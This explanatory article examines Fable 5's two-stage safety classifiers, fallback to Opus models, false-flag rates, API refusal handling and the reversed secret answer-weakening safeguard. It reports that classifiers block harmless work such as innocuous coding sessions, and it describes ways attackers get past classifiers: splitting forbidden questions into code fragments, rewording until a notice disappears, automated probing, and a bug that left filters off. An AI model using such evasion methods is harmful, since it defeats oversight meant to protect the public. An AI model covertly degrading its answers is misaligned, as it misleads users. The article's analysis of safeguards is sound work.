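The word "constitutional" refers to a list of rules, written in ordinary language, about what the classifier should allow or withhold. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Language models use the rules to write large numbers of example conversations for training the classifier.

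For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic said it started somewhat differently, by collecting conversations that broke its rules and altering them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then had automated attackers try to get past the classifiers, added their attacks to the training data and repeated the process. In January, Cunningham and colleagues had still listed automated attacks as a future way to improve the training data. By October, Anthropic had an automated attacker that matched or beat the best human attempts in all 24 comparisons on its biology classifiers.

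Anthropic also gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, running commands and acting on the results, which it thinks are what make widespread abuse possible. Long tasks are hard to classify because the training label ("harmful" or "harmless") covers the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every point along the way. If two conversations begin with the same harmless page of debugging and only one turns into an attack, ordinary training would teach the probe to give that page a 50% chance of being harmful.

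Cunningham and colleagues fixed this by concentrating the training on the points where the probe gives its highest harm scores. The probe can then score the shared page as harmless without penalty and raise its score when the attack begins. The method also heavily penalizes false alarms with high scores, because a single false alarm in live use ends the answer. A probe trained this way will let a dangerous task continue for as long as it looks like an ordinary one.

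### What Anthropic hasn't disclosed about biology

Anthropic has disclosed much less about the biology classifier. In its August post, the company said the classifier learns from a constitution, but it didn't mention a probe or a second stage, name the model that does the classifying, or give the threshold for a flag.

Anthropic probably uses much the same design for biology as for cybersecurity, since Cunningham and colleagues first developed it on questions about biological and chemical weapons. But outsiders can't work out the biology classifier's error rates from what Anthropic has published. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August is a change in the number of flags. Readers can't convert it into a false positive rate without knowing how many of the flagged requests were harmless before and after, and it gives no information about false negatives.

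### More than the typed message

The classifiers check everything Fable 5 takes in, not just the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's help page, this includes files, web search results, the app's memory of earlier chats, and material from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as email. An office manager's request for a summary of the week's messages could be flagged because one of them has a security consultant's report attached, and she may not know which message caused the switch to Opus 4.8.

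Anthropic has good reason to check this material because some attackers split a forbidden question into fragments, scatter them through code, and ask the model to reassemble and answer it. If a classifier checked only the typed message, this attack would look like a request to analyze code.

Checking every part of a conversation only helps if the conversation reaches the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, this traffic came from roughly 50,000 people and was labeled "internal use". The incident predates Fable 5 and involved an older, narrower filter, but the same kind of mistake would also defeat the new ones. Cunningham and colleagues had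 warned that a bug in the surrounding software can be as effective as a jailbreak.

### The safety margin and the false flags

Cybersecurity requests range from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, with requests that could serve a defender or an attacker in between. The classifiers block the dangerous requests, the ones in between, and a safety margin of requests that are only slightly more harmless than those. Anthropic said in June that a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through.

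The margin is meant to catch dangerous requests that look a little safer than they are. It also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the boundary will usually unlock only requests in the margin. Anthropic classed the Amazon researchers' discovery as one of these weak jailbreaks.

The margin makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. In June, Anthropic counted harmless requests in the margin as false positives. In the September system card, it used the term for "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude the margin. The definition affects the meaning of claims such as the one in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* that the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives than before.

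Whichever definition Anthropic uses, most flags are likely to be false because harmful requests are rare. The numbers in this example are invented, though they roughly match the share of traffic that the published probe escalated. Suppose Fable 5 handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. The probe escalates 99% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the rest. The second stage then flags 97% of the escalated harmful exchanges and 10% of the escalated harmless ones.

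| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Escalated by the probe | 990 | 49,950 |
| Flagged after the second stage | about 960 | 4,995 |

The system flags about 5,955 exchanges, and roughly 84% of those flags are false. The system is still fairly good, since it misses only 40 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only 1 in 200 harmless ones. If only 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, about 98% of its flags would be false, even though it would be just as accurate at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

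Using the same invented numbers, suppose Anthropic widens the margin by lowering the second stage's threshold, so that this stage keeps 99% of the harmful exchanges and 20% of the harmless ones. It now flags about 20 more harmful exchanges and 4,995 more harmless ones, or about 250 harmless exchanges for each extra harmful one. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the 20 harmful exchanges would have led to. It looks terrible if they were questions about a known software crash, but it could easily be worth it if they were steps toward a new pathogen.

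People who run long tasks are more likely to encounter false flags. If the rate of one false flag per 200 harmless exchanges applied to each exchange independently, a harmless coding session of 100 exchanges would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. Real errors cluster, so many sessions would have none and some would have several. A programmer who works all day on tasks close to the boundary of what gets flagged will still notice the classifiers much more than someone who asks Fable 5 a few questions about a contract.

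### Twenty-seven turns before a flag

The most direct published test of the cybersecurity classifiers without evasion attempts used ExploitBench, an exploit-writing benchmark. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build an exploit (99.3%). The flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300, where a turn is one step of the model's work, such as running a command and getting the result.

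The classifiers did very well in testing at eventually detecting an open attempt to write an exploit. The delay makes sense because the early steps of exploit writing (studying a patch, building the program, making it crash) look a lot like ordinary debugging. 10a Labs, an outside company that tested the safeguards, found that they responded to the broader pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together. Anthropic could set the classifiers to flag sooner, but they would then interrupt more programmers who are only fixing a bug.

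The 27 turns cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't measure Fable 5's scores on these tests. It reasoned that because the classifiers fire consistently, Fable 5 must perform almost identically to the model it falls back to. But until a classifier fires, the model doing the work has all of Mythos 5's ability. In the apps, Opus 4.8 then takes over in the same conversation, so it can build on what the stronger model has already worked out.

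How much this helps Opus 4.8 depends on what Fable 5 does in those turns, which Anthropic hasn't described. If Fable 5 only gets the program to crash, Opus 4.8 gains little, since it can nearly always do that by itself. A flag at turn 27 may well come before the later stages, where Opus 4.8 usually fails. But Fable 5 might already have found the right way to attack the flaw and written down a plan, which could be what Opus 4.8 needs.

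The attempts may also have varied widely around the average of 27 turns. If the chance of a flag were the same at every turn, about one attempt in six would have been flagged within five turns, and about one in ten would have run past 60 without a flag. The longest unflagged runs matter most for uplift, and Anthropic gave no figures for them. It also didn't say what happened in the three attempts that the safeguards never flagged, which may have made no progress or produced full exploits.

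The evidence supports a weaker claim than "no uplift", which is that the classifiers prevent Fable 5 from openly completing most exploits. Anthropic could test "no uplift" by running ExploitBench on Fable 5 with fallback switched on, letting Opus 4.8 finish each flagged attempt, and comparing the result with the 5.56 milestones that Opus 4.8 reaches alone. It has published no such test. In September, Anthropic repeated the "no uplift" claim for Fable 5.1 with the same argument, and again reported no cybersecurity capability scores for the model with its safeguards on.

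## Choosing what happens after a flag

When a classifier stops Fable 5, Anthropic has to choose what the user gets instead. Most flags are probably false, so this choice mainly affects honest users. It also affects attackers, who can reword a request and send it again. They learn more from each attempt if they can see whether a classifier caught it.

A company can refuse a flagged request, pass it openly to a weaker model, or weaken the answer without saying so. It can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training.

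| Response | What an honest user loses | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole answer | Which requests trigger a flag |
| Pass the request openly to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the models | Which requests trigger a flag |
| Weaken the answer in secret | Some quality, and any way of knowing that it is missing | Very little from a single answer |
| Remove the knowledge in training | That knowledge, on every request | Nothing about a classifier, since none has to act |

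### The case for an open handover

Anthropic argued in its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". This is hard to dispute for honest users. Fallback also adds little security risk, because a refusal would show an attacker just as clearly that a classifier had fired, and anyone could already choose Opus 4.8. The main exception is a long task in which Opus 4.8 takes over work that Fable 5 has already started.

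The argument for handing flagged requests to a substitute model holds only if the substitute is good enough to help and weak enough to be safe. Whether Opus 4.8 is good enough depends on the job. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks at the command line, Anthropic reported 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 88.0% for Mythos 5. On the harder set of tasks in FrontierCode, which tests changes to real open-source projects, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Fable 5 scored 29.3%. A programmer may not notice any difference when Opus 4.8 handles a routine bug fix, but on a job near the limit of Fable 5's abilities, Opus 4.8 could fail where Fable 5 would have succeeded.

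Opus 4.8 is capable enough to need its own classifiers, and these can block a request that was already flagged on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises users whose request is blocked a second time to edit the message and retry.

The two sets of classifiers therefore sort requests into three groups. Fable 5 answers most of them, Opus 4.8 answers those that Anthropic considers acceptable only from a weaker model, and neither answers the worst, such as a request for ransomware. This is sensible, and fallback would be much harder to defend if the second set didn't block the worst requests. But penetration testers can rely least on getting an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, because their legitimate work can look enough like an attack to trigger both sets. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens.

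### OpenAI did it first

OpenAI had already rerouted flagged cybersecurity requests between its own models. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), for a coding model, lists "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among the safeguards.

OpenAI's monitor also had two stages. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then sorted it by risk. OpenAI made the test set difficult by filling it with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. On that set, the reasoning model caught 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. The live figures were probably better because the test was so difficult. Still, if OpenAI had refused every flagged answer in the test, about three in four refusals would have been mistakes. A company with a monitor like that has a strong reason to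 offer a weaker model instead of refusing.

At first, OpenAI seems to have switched models without notifying users. In *Ask HN* (2026), a developer described a GPT-5.3-Codex session on February 12 that suddenly slowed down and felt different. The developer turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted what appears to be an OpenAI statement that the company planned to add notices about rerouting. By April, users were seeing a notice, according to the blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). One log and a second-hand quotation are weak evidence, but they are consistent with each other and with the system card. The log also suggests that a company can't easily hide a switch from a user who looks for it.

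OpenAI later adopted a different design for some of its GPT-5.6 models. According to its help page, the system holds a suspicious request for an additional automated check, then either continues the answer or blocks it. Users may be able to retry on a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI promises that this control won't switch them without telling them. An honest user who passes the check waits longer but still gets the stronger model's answer, which is better than what Anthropic's fallback offers. If the check blocks an honest user, they get no answer unless they retry. An account with many recent flags may also face the check on every request, including those unrelated to security or biology.

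OpenAI's rules for developers are harsher. OpenAI warns in its API documentation that suspicious cybersecurity activity above certain thresholds can lead to an error and temporary loss of access to the model.

### Removing the knowledge in training

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

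The removal therefore reversed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, probably because writing exploits requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. Moonshot couldn't have removed those skills without making the model much worse at programming. Switching from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 has a far larger effect, at least on Anthropic's Firefox test, where it reduces the number of full exploits by about nine tenths. However, the tests aren't comparable in detail, and the switch only helps if a classifier flags the request.

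Moonshot had a good reason to settle for a small reduction. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on their own computer, where Moonshot can't make them use a classifier or a substitute model. A change made in training stays in the downloaded copy, although a determined user could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Anthropic runs Fable 5 on systems it controls, so it has better options than removing the knowledge from the model. Removal would also have denied that knowledge to the vetted defenders who use Mythos 5, unless Anthropic had trained a separate model for them. And Anthropic can retrain a classifier after launch, as it did for biology in August, without retraining Fable 5.

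### The safeguard that weakened answers in secret

Anthropic did try secretly weakening Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier AI systems. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), infrastructure for spreading the training across many machines, and the design of specialized AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic wrote that these safeguards, unlike the others, "will not be visible to the user".

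Anthropic named three possible methods: prompt modification, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behavior by training a small number of weights. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) highlighted Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

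Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban does little to stop the people most willing to break it. Anthropic also admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document. In the launch post, Anthropic mentioned only three of the four safeguards, those for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever one of those three triggered a fallback.

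*Behold Mythos!* reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the secret weakening "shockingly hostile". Goldman also quoted Ball's warning that it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that Anthropic would underhandedly reduce his access to a leading model. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, an objection that didn't depend on the secrecy.

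*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds practical objections. Users can't report a false positive they can't see, so Anthropic would lose information and some of the pressure it needs to improve the classifier. Anthropic could also widen the safeguard without outsiders noticing. And much research on AI safety looks like frontier development, so safety researchers couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was giving them its best work.

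The system's secrecy also conflicted with Anthropic's own rules for its models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points to a passage in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The passage says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and Anthropic had trained the model to be open in this way.

#### The best defense of the first version

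In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the strongest defense of the secrecy, although he thought Anthropic should never have tried it. If users see a notice whenever a classifier fires, attackers can keep changing a request until the notice disappears, so the company has to block a much wider range of requests, most of them harmless. Without a notice, attackers can't easily tell which changes worked, and the classifier can stay narrow. The UK AI Security Institute has published an automated attack of this kind, which improves its prompts by checking which ones a classifier flags.

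Anthropic gave the same explanation in its apology, which Willison reproduced: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. An invisible safeguard could launch sooner and with very few false positives.

This defense is based only on the number of requests Anthropic would have weakened. Mowshowitz pointed out that many more people would worry that theirs had been. With made-up but plausible numbers, he argued that weakening 0.03% of requests in secret is much worse than visibly downgrading 0.3% if the secrecy makes people suspicious about 3%. That seems right, because someone who sees a downgrade knows to check the answer or go elsewhere, while someone who suspects a secret one can't find out and may stop trusting good answers too.

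*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also questions the defense of secrecy: if it makes a safeguard harder to beat, why didn't Anthropic use it for cybersecurity and biology, where the stakes seem higher? One possible reason is that a secretly weakened answer can itself do harm. A defender who asked Fable 5 to check a program and got a deliberately poor search might conclude that the program was safe. But AI research has a similar problem, since a scientist might abandon a good idea because Fable 5 had secretly tested it badly.

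Secrecy may not have worked against serious rivals either. One commenter on the post argued that a Chinese team would soon learn to recognize the weakened answers and treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because a team that had never seen the full-strength answers would have nothing to compare the weakened ones with.

#### The reversal

Anthropic gave in late on June 10, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It switched to a visible fallback and revised the system card the next day. A company spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. In the revised passage, Anthropic dropped the 0.03% estimate and wrote only that the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

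One early case shows both a drawback and a benefit of the change. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had asked Fable 5 to check and repair some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and the request went to Opus 4.8. That is not really frontier development, so the wider classifier had probably flagged a harmless request. But the commenter said the work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

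The reversal removed the deception but didn't resolve Howard's complaint that Anthropic was holding back competitors. *Behold Mythos!* compares the visible version to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival applications. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether, but Mowshowitz thought it reasonable for a company to stop customers from using its product to build competing models, whether for safety reasons, business reasons or both.

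Outsiders have less reason to trust Anthropic's judgment on blocking frontier AI development than on its other safeguards meant to prevent catastrophes. Blocking biology makes the product worse for customers the company wants, while this block also slows its rivals. The safety concern may well be sincere, but Anthropic would have a commercial motive for the block even if the risk were small.

#### The model's own objections

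Anthropic also checked whether the secret version was bad for the model itself. It reported in the system card that early prototypes made copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in their reasoning and led to what it called apparent distress. The company tracked this through outward signs and probes of the model's activations. It found that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than running the model without the safeguard.

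Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, which Anthropic doesn't list. Anthropic wrote that it had resolved the main concerns by launch, and that Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some objections.

Nobody knows whether the model can be harmed in this way, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these findings. Mythos 5's outputs also repeatedly included requests that Anthropic not take its reports about itself at face value. The reasoning failures matter in any case, because Anthropic meant to make the model less useful on a few tasks and its early attempts disrupted the model's reasoning instead.

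### A different substitute for each subject

At launch, Anthropic planned to send requests flagged in its apps to the most recent Opus model. Under that rule, all of them would have moved to Opus 5 when it came out. Instead, Anthropic moved the biology and chemistry requests and left the offensive cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8.

For biology, Anthropic explained in August that Opus 5 is capable but can't give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5 could. The company doesn't explain why it kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. It most likely considered Opus 5 too good at hacking to be a safe substitute. Opus 5 also has its own fallback rules, so it might have passed some cybersecurity requests on again.

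Using the same substitute for cybersecurity and biology is convenient, but a new model's abilities don't all improve at the same rate. Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was much larger in writing exploits than in most biology tests. If Opus 5 improved as unevenly, it could be safe to use for one subject but not the other.

The split leaves security professionals worse off than biologists. Biologists got a newer substitute within about two months of the launch, while penetration testers still got the same substitute as in June. Each time Anthropic improves Fable, penetration testers lose more by being switched. Anthropic will also have to keep Opus 4.8 running until it has a newer model that is weak enough at hacking or has good enough safeguards.

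Anthropic classifies attempts to extract Fable 5's summarized thinking as a kind of distillation on its help page, and it names no substitute model for these requests. A substitute probably wouldn't help a user who wants to check how Fable 5 reached a particular answer, because another model, such as Opus, can only explain how it would solve the problem itself.

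## What users see in the Claude apps

The Claude apps handle a flagged request the same way whichever subject triggered the flag. Anthropic listed the steps on its help page as of October 2026, and they closely match the launch text that Constellation Research quoted in June. If the classifiers flag a request, the app reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation and shows a notice that the model has switched. The answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker, the menu where the user chose Fable 5, then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back.

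The main change since June is that biology requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. They moved when Opus 5 came out in late July, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.219 Major Updates* (2026), while offensive cybersecurity requests stayed with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 at first gave secretly weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI systems, but these requests began following the same sequence as the others after Anthropic's June 11 announcement, which frb1 reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

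Some iPhone users may have seen errors on flagged prompts in the first few days after launch. On June 10, TestingCatalog's *Claude Code Managed Agents and model selector for Voice Mode* (2026) described a setting, still unreleased in a recent iOS build, that would send flagged prompts to Opus instead of showing an error. According to Anthropic's launch text, automatic switching was on by default in the Claude apps, so it isn't clear how many people got the error.

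The picker is easy to overlook. Suppose the pharmacology student from launch week read Opus 4.8's answer about snake venom and then asked for help with the layout of a bibliography. Fable 5 could have done that, but the request would have gone to Opus because the picker was still set to it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a session also stays on the substitute model after a safety flag. But when Claude Code switches because a model is overloaded, it tries the original again on the next message, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration* documentation as of November.

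Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but going straight back to Fable 5 would often just cause another flag.

### Why switching back can trigger another flag

A language model reads the whole conversation each time it answers, and the classifiers check everything the model reads. If the student selected Fable 5 again and asked about the bibliography, the classifiers would check the venom question again, along with Opus's answer, which might well contain more about the toxin than the question did.

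Anthropic says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. It should help most when the wording caused the flag, such as when a programmer describes a routine bug in the language of hacking. Editing would have done little for the student in June, when nearly all biology requests went to Opus, because the student would have had to take the biology out of the question. The student would have done better to keep the Opus answer and open a new conversation for the bibliography.

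Editing also does little if the flag came from something the user didn't type, such as a file or a web search result. Removing the file or starting a new conversation is more likely to help, although the app's memory or a connected email account could bring the same material back.

In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 can happen before the user has asked for anything. The first request of a session includes background material, such as the project's file of standing instructions (CLAUDE.md) and a summary of recent changes to its files. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello ' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quoted a launch-week report from a user whose session switched after they typed only "hello!". Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) describes what appears to be the same report, filed on June 9 by Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling, who had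 seen the switch in six sessions in a row. Famulare suspected that the cause was the names of the data sources connected to Claude Code, one of which included the words "Global Burden of Disease". That explanation is consistent with what Anthropic says the classifiers read, but Famulare could not inspect the classifiers.

Users can test for this by starting Claude Code with `claude --safe-mode`, which turns off the instruction file, connected tools and other customizations. If the flag goes away, one of them was probably the cause. If it doesn't, the user's files may still be responsible, because Claude Code still sends directory names and the summary of recent changes, and a folder named after a virus could be enough to trigger the flag.

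### Turning automatic switching off

The setting "Switch models when a message is flagged" is on by default. It is under Settings > Capabilities in the apps and in the `/config` menu in Claude Code. If it is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and retry on Fable 5 or send the same message to a less capable model.

Most people should probably leave it on. Someone who wants a contract summarized or a function fixed usually cares more about getting an answer than about which model wrote it, and anyone who wants to know can check the label.

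Turning off switching makes sense for users who would rather have no answer than one from Opus, such as a researcher comparing models or a company whose rules approve Fable 5 by name for a certain job. It also suits users who expect to reword a flagged request. One person replying to Anthropic's June 11 announcement complained about having to stop Opus, reopen the picker, select Fable 5 and retry. With switching off, that user could have edited the message before Opus started.

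In Claude Code, the off position for automatic switching is now called "Ask each time". The first time a flag would switch models, Claude Code may ask whether to switch automatically from then on, and it saves the answer for later sessions. A user who chooses to stay on Fable 5 therefore also turns off automatic switching, perhaps without realizing it.

The setting matters more when the model is working as an agent, because there may be nobody around to answer the question. An agent can also hand parts of a job to subagents, which are separate helpers with their own conversations. As of November, Claude Code handled the different cases like this, provided a fallback model was available:

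| Where the flag occurs | Switch automatically | Ask each time |
|---|---|---|
| Main conversation | The fallback model takes over and stays | Claude Code pauses and asks |
| Subagent | The fallback model takes over in that subagent only | The subagent fails, and the main agent decides what to do next |
| Script that can't show a prompt | The fallback model takes over | The turn ends with a refusal |

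Someone who leaves a job running overnight with "Ask each time" selected could come back to find that it stopped after ten minutes. Automatic switching avoids this, but Opus could end up doing the night's work, so the better setting depends on whether the user would accept work from Opus.

Until version 2.1.318 of Claude Code, subagents switched models whenever a fallback was available, even if the user had turned switching off. Users who had turned it off to be sure of getting Fable 5 could still receive work that Opus had done.

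### When the model changes in the middle of a job

An agent task can run for hours from one instruction, and any step can trigger a flag. Anthropic says automatic switching works the same way in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, as in the other apps. It has published much more detail about Claude Code.

In Claude Code, a switch in the main conversation puts a notice in the session transcript. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that at launch Claude Code also recorded the switch as a separate event in its logs, not in the text of the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. Similarly, a programmer can't tell from the finished code alone where Fable 5 stopped and Opus began.

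Hyrax claimed that users got no notification at launch. This is probably wrong, at least for the main conversation. Anthropic promised a notice in its launch text, and MCP Directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, a user guide published two days after the launch, describes one that appears in the transcript. But a single notice is easy to miss in a long session, and the guide warns that a user who never checks the status line "can run half a day on the wrong model".

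Switches are harder to follow in subagents because they don't change the main session's model. A session that displays Fable 5 throughout may therefore include work by Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the transcript notice only for the main conversation. Anyone who needs to know which model did each part of a job can check the logs.

After a switch, Opus continues from the existing conversation, including any plan Fable 5 has written and the results of any commands it has run. Claude Code also keeps the effort level, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The same level may produce a different amount of reasoning in Opus, because Anthropic calibrates the levels separately for each model.

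*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone in Claude Code and 17.6% for those where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% in the comparison with the first group. Most of Fable 5's advantage seems to have disappeared after a switch, but the two groups contained different tasks. The classifiers mainly diverted science questions, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

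On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5 even though 20.9% of its trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the system card. Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on this test, so even if the switched trials had lost that whole difference, the overall score would have dropped by only about one point. A switch lowers the score much more on tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do.

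The switch to Opus 4.8 matters more when it happens early in a long task. If a classifier flags one step in the first few minutes of a six-hour task, Opus does nearly all the work, including the harmless parts that Fable 5 could have done. Staying on Opus is a sensible default for a short chat because it avoids repeated flags, but in a long task, one line in a file can leave the user without the stronger model for hours. Users can return to Fable 5 with the `/model` command, but they have to notice the switch first.

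This also makes user reports of frequent flags hard to interpret. In July, rentierdigital logged 42 requests over four days and found that a model other than Fable 5 had answered 29 of them, or 69%. The classifiers flagged every session that involved authentication or a security audit, but no writing or planning sessions. The 69% is a fair measure of how often this user missed out on Fable 5, but the classifiers may have flagged far fewer than 29 requests, since one flag early in a session is enough to send all the later requests to Opus.

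The first biology flag moves a session to Opus 5, which has its own biology classifiers but no fallback model. If those classifiers flag a later request, the user gets a refusal. Opus 5 blocks much less biology than Fable 5, so it should still answer many of the questions Fable 5 hands over.

### If ordinary work keeps triggering flags

In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic says that frequent fallback is expected on security and biology projects and is "not an account flag".

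Users can report a mistake through "Send feedback", according to Anthropic's help page in October. In June, the company told people to run `/feedback` in Claude Code or click thumbs-down on the fallback in the Claude app or Cowork. Reports help Anthropic narrow the classifiers later, but they don't unblock the current conversation.

Choosing Opus from the start is often simpler for someone whose work triggers a flag nearly every day. They were rarely getting Fable 5 for that work anyway, and they avoid the interruptions and any charges for blocked requests. They can still use Fable 5 in separate conversations on other subjects.

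Biologists who switch to Opus need to choose Opus 5 by name. As of October, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has roughly the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8, while the newer Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and hands dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. In November, typing `/model opus` in Claude Code gave most users Opus 5.5, which could flag a biologist's request again.

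Opus 5 lets programmers scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests for exploits or penetration testing may still go to Opus 4.8. Classmethod reported in July that Anthropic expected the cybersecurity classifiers to trigger about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Opus 5 should therefore be a good choice for reviewing code for security flaws but much less useful for penetration testers, who may need to apply for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program instead. Life-science organizations have a separate verification program.

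## Handling a flagged request through the API

When software calls Fable 5 through the API, a flag simply ends the request unless the developer has set up fallback.

Suppose the pharmacology student had asked about snake venom in launch week through a tutoring company's app that runs on the API. The company's software would have received a response like this one, shortened here:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
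  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "category": "bio",
    "explanation": "(a sentence to show the user)"
  },
  "content": [],
  "usage": { "input_tokens": 1180, "output_tokens": 0 }
}
```

This response arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a classifier refusal as a normal response, not an error. Software that checks only for errors will therefore treat it as an answer, and because `content` is empty, the student would probably have seen a blank reply. The company might not have noticed, because a dashboard that counts failed requests would have counted this one as a success.

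Software can reliably detect a refusal by checking whether `stop_reason` is "refusal". Testing for empty content misses flags that come partway through an answer, and testing for a particular category misses refusals that don't have one. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when software streams an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes, the refusal comes only at the end. By then the user may have read several paragraphs.

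### The categories

As of November, the `category` field had six possible values:

| Category | What it means |
|---|---|
| `cyber` | The request could help with cyber harm, such as malware or exploits |
| `bio` | The request could help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods |
| `frontier_llm` | The request could help develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's |
| `reasoning_extraction` | The request asks the model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer |
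| `general_harms` | The request falls under some other part of Anthropic's usage policy |
| `null` | The refusal doesn't match any named category |

The list of categories has grown since June. The launch guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, listed only `cyber`, `bio` and `reasoning_extraction`, and allowed for refusals with no category. Anthropic added `frontier_llm` later that month, after it stopped secretly weakening answers. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company promised to give API users a reason for each `frontier_llm` refusal. It added `general_harms` after that.

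Developers can easily trigger `reasoning_extraction` by accident. Many prompts tell a model to think in a scratchpad before answering or to fill in a "reasoning" field in a structured reply, and Anthropic lists both as common causes. The instruction may be in a tool description that nobody has checked recently. This category has no substitute model, so the developer has to change the prompt. The prompt can still ask for a short explanation of the answer, and a separate setting returns a summary of the model's thinking.

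### Three ways to retry

A developer can let Anthropic's servers retry a flagged request, let Anthropic's code library (SDK) do it, or write their own retry code. The SDK handles refusals through middleware, which sits between the developer's program and the API.

| Method | Main advantage | Where it works, as of November |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side fallback | One request, one response, and no retry code to maintain | The Claude API and the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages |
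| SDK middleware | The developer sets it up once for the whole program | Any platform, with an Anthropic SDK |
| Manual retry with fallback credit | Full control over when and how to switch | The Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry |

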